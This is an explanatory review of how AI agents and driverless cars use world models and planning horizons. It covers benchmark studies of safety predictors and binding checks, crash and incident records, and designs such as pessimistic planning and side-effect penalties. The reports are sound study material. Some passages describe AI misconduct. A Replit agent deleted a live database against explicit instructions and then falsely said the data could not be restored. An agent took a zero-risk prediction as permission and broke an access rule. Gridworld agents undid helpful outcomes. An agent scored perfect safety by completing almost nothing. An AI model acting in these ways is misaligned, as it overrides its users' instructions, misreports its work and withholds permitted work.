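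Zhao and colleagues found that, in the digital tasks, 88–95% of consultations with the predictor were followed by a change in the proposed action, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0–20%. Sometimes the agent treated the prediction as permission. One agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report because filing was irreversible. The predicted risk was zero, so the agent filed the report as drafted, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

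### How far ahead the predictors could see

Zhao and colleagues separately tested seven predictors on recorded tasks. Each predictor received the history up to some point and the agent's proposed action, then had to judge whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The latest action judged was the sixth in the digital tasks and the third in the household tasks.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because most actions break no rule. Suppose 10 actions in 100 do. A predictor that never flags a violation is 90% accurate. One that flags three of the ten violations and nothing else is 93% accurate, though it misses seven. Recall, the share of actual violations that the predictor flags, is a better measure. It is 0% for the first predictor and 30% for the second.

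For several predictors, recall dropped sharply after the first action while accuracy barely changed. Recall recovered for some predictors at later steps in the household tasks. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict what agents will observe, kept a fairly steady recall when it judged a later action without working through the steps in between. Some less accurate predictors also had steadier recall than more accurate ones, so choosing a predictor by accuracy can mean choosing one that misses more violations.

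The drop in recall may partly come from errors growing along the rollout, as they do in learned models of robots and games, but the task also became harder in another way. To judge the third action, a predictor has to guess what the agent will do second and third, and the correct answer depends on what one particular agent did. A predictor might rightly foresee that an agent with access to private records could leak them, and still be marked wrong because this agent didn't. The drop therefore reflects poor knowledge of the environment as well as the difficulty of predicting an agent's later actions, which also arises in the Professor Procrastinate case.

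Predictors missed some violations because they lacked the relevant rule, not because they failed to foresee what would happen. They often had better recall when they received the full rules of the task than when they had only general safety guidance or rules from other tasks. For example, a predictor that hasn't been given the rule that names are confidential may correctly predict that a report will contain names but not flag this as a violation. Giving it that rule would help, but adding steps of lookahead wouldn't.

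### Reversed and verified predictions

Zhao and colleagues altered the binding check to test whether agents respond to the content of a prediction. One version reversed the check's verdicts, so that risky actions passed and safe ones didn't. Another replaced the prediction with a real test, running the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Each cell gives the safety score and then task completion in the digital tasks.

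| Basis of the check | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Ordinary prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Test in a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed check, which blocks harmless actions, gave the highest safety scores. Most proposed actions are harmless, so it stopped nearly everything, and an agent that does nothing doesn't break any rules.

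Four milder alterations removed or garbled the explanation but kept the verdict. When an irrelevant sentence replaced the explanation, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score was 3.5 points higher than with ordinary predictions. Zhao and colleagues take such results as evidence that agents don't faithfully use the content of predictions. That seems too strong for this case. The check still used the original verdicts to block actions, so it isn't surprising that the agent stayed safe. Its task completion also fell by 10.5 points, presumably because it no longer had information on how to fix the blocked action. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, three of the four alterations lowered both scores, so the explanations evidently mattered there.

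The results of testing actions in a copy of the environment matter most for whether a better world model would fix the problem. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, the tests raised safety by 12.9 points over no check, compared with 2.7 for ordinary predictions, and slightly raised task completion. For the other two agents, they improved safety no more than ordinary predictions did. All three agents still committed violations. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to agents failing to apply what the tests showed to later decisions, but each test covered only one action and only the harms that the available checks could detect. Even an agent that fully obeyed a perfect one-step forecast (H = 1) would commit some delayed violations.

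One household case shows how a correct prediction can still lead to harm. An agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The binding check blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor again flagged the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 threshold for blocking an action. The agent poured and failed the safety test. The predictor looked far enough ahead and its model included the live strip, but it gave the danger too little weight, which is closer to an error of values.

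### Broken rules and moral errors

All these safety scores count broken rules, which are only a proxy for moral errors. An agent may open a record without permission and leave no one worse off, or it may do serious harm that no rule covers. HarnessAudit's score adds up the penalties for each type of rule and caps the total, so once the total reaches the cap, further violations of the same type add no penalty, however many people they affect.

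Gemini-3.7-Flash had a perfect safety score but completed 4.7% of its tasks. A single score for rule-following would rank it first. But if the unfinished tasks included a complaint about a dangerous product, or a refund that somebody needed for rent, doing nothing would also have been wrong. The disinfecting robot makes the same mistake when it never treats a room.

### Two systems that did better

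Other experiments have been more encouraging. SafePred, by Chen and colleagues, is a binding check that makes two predictions in words about an agent's proposed action. One describes how the screen will change, and the other describes the action's effect on the rest of the task, including any irreversible obstacle it creates. The predictor doesn't simulate every step in between, because Chen and colleagues consider such rollouts unreliable. It compares both predictions with a written list of policies. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises both the action and its overall plan.

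The SafePred experiments used 100 tasks from two categories of OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. Without a guardrail, the agent complied with the policies in 87% of tasks and completed 22%. With a guardrail that judged only the current situation, it complied in 93% and completed 24%. With SafePred, it complied in 99% and completed 35%. SafePred used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent and took three times as long.

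The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is much weaker. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the tasks as having long-term risks, such as leaving a password in a script. The unguarded agent complied with the policies in 41 of them, and SafePred raised this to 44. Subtracting the short-term tasks from SafePred's total shows that it completed 11 of the 44, or 25%, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent. Their table lists 35%, which is SafePred's success rate over all 100 tasks. The same error affects their test of long-term prediction. Removing long-term prediction reduced the number of compliant tasks by three and completed tasks by one, whereas the table implies that the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. SafePred's advantage looks larger over the guardrail without foresight, which completed only three of the 44 tasks.

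The policies also require every action to help with the task, so "compliance" partly measures competence. In one case, the predictor usefully flagged a badly written security fix because it would have corrupted the file.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, trained a language model to predict the environment and let the agent decide at each step how far ahead to look, if at all. In the simplest version, the agent itself is untrained. It chooses how many steps to simulate, runs the simulation, reflects on the result and then acts. With Qwen3-8B on the ALFWorld household tasks, this agent succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 19% for an agent that reasoned and acted without simulation and 29% for one that searched through futures it had imagined itself. Besides lookahead, it had the advantage of a predictor trained on expert demonstrations and earlier attempts in the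 same environment, which the other two agents hadn't seen.

In a second version, the researchers also trained the agent, in three stages. They first found which length of lookahead made the expert's action most likely at each step of a demonstration, after subtracting a small penalty for each simulated step. The agent then learned to imitate both the action and the length. Finally, it practised in the environment with a reward for success and the same kind of penalty for looking ahead. This agent reached 88.6%. Without the practice stage it reached 71.4%, barely above the 70.7% of an agent that imitated experts without simulation. When the researchers fixed the length of lookahead instead, success peaked at three steps and then fell as the predictions became less accurate.

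### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. SafePred, a binding check, improved rule-following, as did the binding checks in all four of Zhao and colleagues' digital comparisons. The studies differ more clearly on task completion, which rose with SafePred and mostly fell in the later study. A likely reason is that SafePred's agent was weak. GPT-4o completed only 22% of its tasks without help, so advice on a better plan could help it complete many more. The newer agents already completed 84–90% of the digital tasks, so an extra check was more likely to interrupt a successful attempt than to fix a failing one. Running SafePred with a current agent on the same 100 tasks would test this explanation.

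The quality of the predictor explains part of the remaining difference. *Imagine-then-Plan* used a predictor trained on the environment it predicted, and Li and colleagues' results show how much such training helps. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' comparisons predicted with general-purpose models. But accuracy can't explain all of the difference, because Qian and colleagues' agents had an exact simulator and still did worse.

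Those agents had never practiced deciding when a simulation was worth running or how to use the result. The practice stage took the trained agent from 71% to 89%, though some of that gain may come from practice at the tasks themselves, which tends to help an agent with or without a simulator.

The reward used in that training also determines what the agent learns to look for. It rose when the agent finished the task and fell with every simulated step, so the agent learned to look ahead where doing so helped it finish. Looking far enough ahead to see a harm to someone else only lowers the agent's reward if that harm doesn't interfere with the task. An agent trained this way on real work could become very good at foreseeing its own failures while learning not to look for harm to others.

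## Records of deployed systems: crashes, health care, content ranking and deleted data

Laboratory tests of agents mostly count broken rules, while the records of deployed systems include deaths, patients who went without help, and files that nobody could recover. Two car crashes are unusually well documented, because driverless cars log many times a second what their software detects and predicts. Neither car's system is still on the road.

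### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

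| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
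| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions. One position doesn't reveal a direction of travel, which is also why Talvitie's model couldn't predict the bullseyes in the video game. So after most changes the software treated the woman as standing still, although she was walking across the lane. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car or a cyclist would.

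The software also had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. That gap alone need not have been fatal, because the software could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her observed speed and direction if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The fault was in the software's world model, which represented someone who had already walked across part of the road in the same way as something that had just appeared. A longer horizon wouldn't have helped, because an object predicted to stand still is no more in the way after thirty seconds than after three. The car also had enough time to stop. At 44.7 mph, it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The radar had detected the pedestrian 3.5 seconds before that point.

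The emergency rules made things worse. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so when the software recognised an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. After that, it would brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. By then, hard braking within the system's limits could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. A rule that ignores the benefit of a slower, more survivable impact is closer to wrong values than to a bad forecast, although Uber was relying on the operator to brake in such cases.

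The operator was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

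Uber could have foreseen a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Its operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and it trained those operators on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies. Uber is in the same position as Bob in the Stanford encyclopedia's table, because it had the relevant fact and didn't use it.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, each car again carried two people. The revised software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, could predict a pedestrian crossing at any point on the road, and braked hard even if that would only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time.

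Volvo also ran a simulation, testing its factory-fitted braking against 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although it started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors. Still, if Volvo's figures are roughly right, a horizon of a couple of seconds would usually have been enough.

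### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco crossed a street against the signal. She walked through the lane of an empty Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before impact, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

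Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, worked out why the car moved again. Cruise (2024) filed a partly redacted version of the analysis with California's utilities regulator. The explanation has four steps.

1. After any collision, the software estimated whether the impact was to the front, rear, left or right. To do this it used the object's last tracked position.
2. The woman was so low and so close that the relevant laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact.
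3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a less drastic response, which was to pull over into the outermost lane, away from traffic.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.

Exponent calls the misread impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. But both look equally important to what the car did, since correcting either one would probably have kept it still. Recognising the object as a person wouldn't have helped, because after a collision the software already treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian.

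The pull-over had a sensible purpose, and more steps of lookahead wouldn't have stopped it, because every rollout of the manoeuvre looks safe if the model has nobody under the car. Sensor data could have corrected the model while the car was moving. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and a front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion. The software eventually stopped the car because of a mismatch in wheel rotation, without detecting that the car was dragging someone.

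An earlier gap in the model is more contentious. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they might hit each other. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have failed too.

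*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws a harsher conclusion from the same material. It cites a passage in Exponent's report implying that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The arithmetic supports this if the brakes were good. She was 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph. Braking at 0.9 g, it would have stopped in about 3.8 metres, which left a third of a second to react, but the car took about half a second just to send the braking command.

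Koopman argues more generally that the car had reason to slow down well before that. It tracked a pedestrian stranded in traffic a few feet away, and then tracked the Nissan hitting her. It didn't need to predict that she would land in its lane in order to slow down. Cruise staff called that kind of prediction an "insane hypothetical", which is a fair objection to expecting the car to forecast her exact path, but much less so to expecting it to notice a dangerous situation.

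Koopman also thinks the car should have waited for a person before moving. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it had already started pulling over. He suggests that public anger over stalled robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced the design. If so, the designers were considering a real problem, but a few seconds of blocked traffic matters very little compared with the risk of driving over someone.

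California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise stated that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had shut down.

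### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

More recent filings describe similar faults in less detail. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, which Amazon owns, collided with a car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going, and plan its path accordingly. This is Zoox's own diagnosis, submitted to NHTSA, not a finding by the regulator.

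Overconfidence can cause harm even when the model includes the right possibilities. Suppose a robotaxi can either brake early or steer behind the other car, which works unless that car stops. Using invented numbers, braking carries a penalty of 5 and a collision a penalty of 100. If the planner estimates a 2% chance that the car will stop, steering has an expected penalty of 2 and looks better than braking. If the true chance is 30%, steering has an expected penalty of 30, which is worse than braking. Both calculations use the same values and the same horizon.

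Zoox found that the fault led to collisions only above 40 mph, presumably because a slower car has time to replace a wrong prediction with a new one. It paused all driverless operation after the crash, then resumed on slower roads two days later. By 17 April it had updated every affected vehicle, and it later filed a recall covering 270 vehicles.

Zoox had recalled its software a month before the crash for nearly the opposite mistake, saying that it might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked harder than necessary. NHTSA linked the cars to four collisions with vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, three of which caused injuries. A designer can't solve the first problem just by making the software expect danger more often, because braking for false alarms may injure people following behind.

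A third Zoox incident, in May 2025, resembled the Cruise crash. Someone on an electric scooter hit a stationary robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it, and the robotaxi then started to move. It didn't touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the original collision. Zoox again paused its driverless cars and updated the software. The Cruise crash nineteen months earlier had already given the industry a reason to check what its cars do when someone is lying next to them.

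A robotaxi can make a dangerous choice because of human error rather than a bad forecast. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped behind a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The immediate error was the worker's, although a finer world model might have made the question unnecessary.

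To a bystander, that incident would look the same as one in which the software misread the bus. Waymo had already recalled its software in 2025 over school buses, and Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that the regulator is now asking whether the fix worked. A software update would not have prevented any violations that resulted from remote workers' answers.

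### A health-care score that predicted spending

The best-known health-care case came to light only when researchers compared thousands of patients, whereas crash investigations usually begin with a single injury. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, studied a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as closer attention from nurses. The score used past insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme.

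At that cut-off, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The score predicted cost reasonably well, and about as accurately for Black patients as for white ones. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how much help Black patients needed.

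To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The main fault was the wrong target, and one experiment comes close to isolating it. The researchers trained new predictors on the same kind of data but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The claims data were therefore detailed enough to identify many more of the sick Black patients, but training to predict cost did not reward ranking them higher.

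Predicting costs over a longer period would probably have helped little, because if Black patients continue to receive less care, five years of predicted costs will understate their need just as one year does. A longer period might help somewhat if untreated illness led to expensive emergencies later, but the study didn't test this.

The score also had a gap in its model, because it predicted patients' costs and not how much the programme would help them. Two equally ill patients might benefit very differently if one has a condition that a nurse can help control and the other doesn't. To do the most good, a planner would need to predict the result of enrolling each patient. That gap matters morally, but it doesn't explain why Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify.

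The score's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The developer and the researchers then tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. This trial showed that a better target was available, but it used past records and didn't track whether patients became healthier.

### Ranking by engagement

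Social media companies have a similar choice of target. Engagement, such as replies, likes and clicks, is easy to record, but it is much harder to measure what users want to see or would be better off seeing. Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023 and described the audit in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025).

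About 800 users installed a browser extension that collected roughly ten tweets from the top of their personalised feed and ten of the newest tweets from accounts they followed. Without being told which feed each tweet came from, users rated tweets from both feeds on what emotions they expressed, how they made the user feel and whether the user wanted to see such tweets.

In the personalised feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the political tweets in the personalised feed made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, but did not prefer its political ones.

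Twitter published part of its ranking code a few weeks after the audit, and the code makes it easier to separate the possible faults. The system predicted the probability of several reactions, multiplied each by a weight and added them up. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had 13.5. Suppose one tweet has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while another has 4% and 5%. (These percentages are invented.) Counting only those two reactions, the scores are

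$$0.10\times0.5+0.01\times13.5=0.185$$

$$0.04\times0.5+0.05\times13.5=0.695$$

The second tweet ranks far higher even though fewer people would like it. If its replies are mostly arguments, the system has the wrong target, because the weights turn an accurate prediction into a ranking that few users would ask for.

The system probably had a coarse model too. It counted both furious and grateful replies simply as replies, although negative feedback and reports of abuse had their own large negative weights. A finer model that separated the two kinds of reply would help only if the company also changed the target to weight them differently.

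Milli and colleagues tested a different target by reranking the collected tweets according to what users said they wanted to see. The new feed contained less anger and less hostility towards the other side, but it may also have shown users more of what they already agreed with. The tweets were the same and the reranking added no lookahead, so the change in target must account for the difference. Users' stated wishes aren't a measure of moral value, though, and a feed that reinforces one side's views could satisfy its readers and still do harm.

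The audit provides little evidence about the effects of the score's short horizon. The published score covered reactions to a tweet soon after somebody saw it, so it would miss any resentment that built up over months. The survey would have missed this too, because it asked people how they felt about individual tweets at one moment. The effect sizes also apply to Twitter as it was in early 2023, and its owners have changed the ranking since.

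### Files lost to an imaginary folder

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a user's computer. He asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. In the log he published, the agent issues a command to create the new folder and then proceeds as if the folder exists. When Gupta looked, the new folder did not exist and his files were gone.

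According to Gupta, the command to create the folder had failed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Suppose the agent moves files A, B and C to a missing folder called "new". File A is renamed "new". File B then takes the same name and overwrites A, and C overwrites B, which leaves only the contents of C in a file named "new". No outside investigator confirmed his reconstruction.

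If he is right, this is a clear case of a coarse model. The agent treated "I issued the command" and "the command worked" as the same state. It was pursuing what Gupta had asked for, so its goal wasn't the problem. Looking ten commands further ahead wouldn't have helped, because the agent would have started from that false state and predicted ten more orderly moves. Listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have exposed the error before any files were lost.

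In the same month, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. This incident is more famous, but it doesn't belong with the previous one, mainly because the agent didn't need a better forecast to avoid the command. Lemkin's instruction already ruled it out. The loss was also reversible, since Lemkin recovered the data after the agent falsely told him that it couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive promised to keep development databases separate from live ones, which limits the damage whatever the cause.

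### Frequency and counterfactuals

These records don't show how often a system predicts wrongly. NHTSA examined 2,759 Cruise reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one. The software may have predicted wrongly in hundreds of the other conflicts without hitting anyone, because the pedestrian stepped back or the car had time to correct itself. It may also have predicted correctly in some of the five collisions but had no way to stop the car in time.

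Uber's testing record has the same gap. Its test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. In the eighteen months before the crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents across all its test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. These figures don't show how often the software lost track of a pedestrian and an attentive operator took over, or how often nobody was in the way. A manager could still have read them as a sign that the software was safe.

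None of these cases is clearly a horizon error, but that is weak evidence that horizon errors are rare. A car's log covers the seconds around an impact, and an investigator knows which seconds to examine. If a decision harms somebody eight months later, that person may never connect the harm to the decision, and the company may have no record of them. Case files will therefore underrepresent errors of any kind whose effects appear late, relative to coarse-model errors that cause sudden injuries.

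The records also don't establish what a longer horizon or a finer model would have done. Uber's simulation comes closest to a test, but it used software with several changes at once, including changes to the memory of past positions, the prediction of crossings and the emergency braking. We can't tell from it which of them, if any, would have saved the woman's life on its own. Cruise's statement that its updated car would have stayed still is about a single event whose outcome was already known.

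A fix that prevents one crash can cause others. Uber said removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a single loop, and the fatal crash happened at nearly 40 mph. Finding out whether the new software was safer overall would require comparing both versions over many ordinary journeys, counting the people hurt by unnecessary braking as well as those the car avoided hitting.

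## Design choices for a planner whose model is incomplete

Uber and Cruise each corrected their software after a crash revealed what its world model was missing. To prevent the first injury, a designer has to choose a planning method without knowing what the model leaves out. Terminal values and variable horizons help little, because they extend the forecast using only what the model already represents. Other methods try to limit the harm a planner does when its forecast is wrong.

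### Planning for the worst plausible model

Suppose the disinfecting robot's designer doesn't trust the estimate that 1% of rooms are occupied. The robot can then have a set of models, each with a different occupancy rate. Under the max-min rule, it scores every policy by its result in the model least favourable to that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest such score:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}V_m(\pi)$$

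Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models, and $V_m(\pi)$ is the value of policy π if model m is true. If a share p of rooms is occupied, treating a room is worth (1 − p) − 50p = 1 − 51p on average. If p can be anything from 0 to 5%, the worst case is −1.55. Leaving the room alone is worth 0 whatever p is, so the robot doesn't treat it. If the true rate is 0.1%, the robot forgoes an average of 0.949 per room.

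One objection to the max-min rule is that the least favourable model determines the choice, however unlikely that model is. The robot refrains whenever the top of the range is above 1.96%, even if nearly all the evidence points to 0.1%. A milder rule minimises the largest possible regret. With a range of 0 to 3%, treating a room loses at most 0.53 and refraining forgoes up to 1, so the robot treats the room under this rule but still refrains under the max-min rule. With the original range, it refrains under both.

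Giving the robot another option can help more than changing the rule. Suppose it can knock first, which lowers the payoff by 0.1, and anybody inside always answers. Knocking and then treating only the empty rooms is worth 0.9 − p, which is 0.85 in the worst case, so the max-min planner knocks. At a true rate of 0.1%, this gives up only 0.05 per room compared with treating every room unannounced. Knocking shows the robot which rooms are occupied, which it can't learn by considering a wider range of occupancy rates.

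*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that selects for itself which world models to plan against. It starts with a probability for each of a vast number of models and updates these probabilities as it observes more. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%, and plans for the worst case among them. It can also ask a mentor, who may be a person, to choose an action. It tends to ask when the mentor might do much better than its own worst-case plan, and always asks when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

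Their main safety result concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor picks the action, is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world model. The proof uses a variant of the true model in which all reward stops for good once E happens, and $c_E$ is the variant's initial probability divided by w. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no observation can make the variant less probable relative to the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the variant in its set. Causing E is then worth zero in the worst case, and the agent does something else or asks. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

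A useful safety guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose w is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a lower bound of −4,999 on the probability of safety, which guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee requires β = 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a long time first can raise w, but even at w = 0.9, β would have to be about 0.99996.

They also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls towards zero. They give no limit on how long either takes. The exact agent needs far too much computation to build, so the evidence is a proof without an experiment.

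Avoiding unprecedented events doesn't always protect people. If nobody has ever opened a window to clear the gas, opening one is unprecedented too. The mentor can remove that obstacle by opening one first. But once the mentor has made a harmful mistake, the theorem no longer protects against the agent repeating it. Coarse models limit the guarantee further, because a program must be able to recognise E from the agent's record of actions and observations. If nothing in that record distinguishes an occupied room from an empty one, the guarantee can cover "treating a room without knocking" but not "treating an occupied room".

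### Penalties for side effects

Worst-case planning still evaluates outcomes by the reward the designer wrote. A side-effect penalty generally discourages the planner from changing the rest of the world. Saisubramanian and colleagues group the main approaches roughly as follows.

| Approach | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from feedback | People report side effects, and the planner reduces them while giving up at most a set amount of task performance | Puts the task first, so it doesn't suit dangerous effects |
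| Restrict changes | The planner leaves doubtful features alone, and asks a person if it can't do the task otherwise | May have to stop if every plan has a side effect |
| Compare with a baseline | The planner pays for departing from how things would otherwise be | Sensitive to the choice of baseline |
| Preserve other goals | The planner earns a reward for remaining able to do other tasks | Assumes the model represents what the side effects change |
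| Rearrange the surroundings | A person changes the environment, for example by covering a rug | Needs a person who can do this |

Baselines and other goals are attractive because nobody has to list the side effects in advance.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed measuring how many possible situations an agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y: 1 if it is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and a number in between that falls with the number of steps. The penalty in state s, compared with a baseline state s′, is

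$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

The agent's total reward is the task reward minus λ times this penalty, where λ sets how much side effects matter. Suppose breaking a vase makes four of ten states unreachable and changes nothing else. The penalty is 0.4, which reduces the total reward by 2 points if λ = 5. The agent will walk around the vase if the detour costs 1 point, but it will still break an egg to make an omelette worth 50 points.

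An older penalty depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, so it is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, which traps it permanently, or take a longer route and push it aside, which leaves it movable. Even if the agent pushes the box aside, it ends up on the far side and can't restore the starting position. The older penalty is therefore the same for both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one and traps the box. Relative reachability gives the corner push a larger penalty, and the agent avoids it.

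### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline causes the most trouble.

| Baseline | The present is compared with | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were when the agent began | Interference: the agent prevents changes that aren't its business |
| Inaction | How things would be if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent undoes the good it has just done |
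| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if it had skipped only its last action | The agent may not prevent delayed harm that it has set in motion |

In the interference test, a sushi dish travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. In the offsetting test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns 50 points for removing it. With the inaction baseline, the intact vase counts as a change because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent therefore collects its points, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break.

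Krakovna and colleagues scaled performance so that 1 was the best possible and 0 was the unwanted behaviour. In the sushi test, relative reachability scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and nearly 1 with the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. In the vase test, its usual discounted form scored 0 with the inaction baseline and did well with the other two. Stepwise inaction was the only baseline that worked for the discounted form in all three worlds. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, so in those two worlds a badly chosen penalty caused harm that was rare or absent without one.

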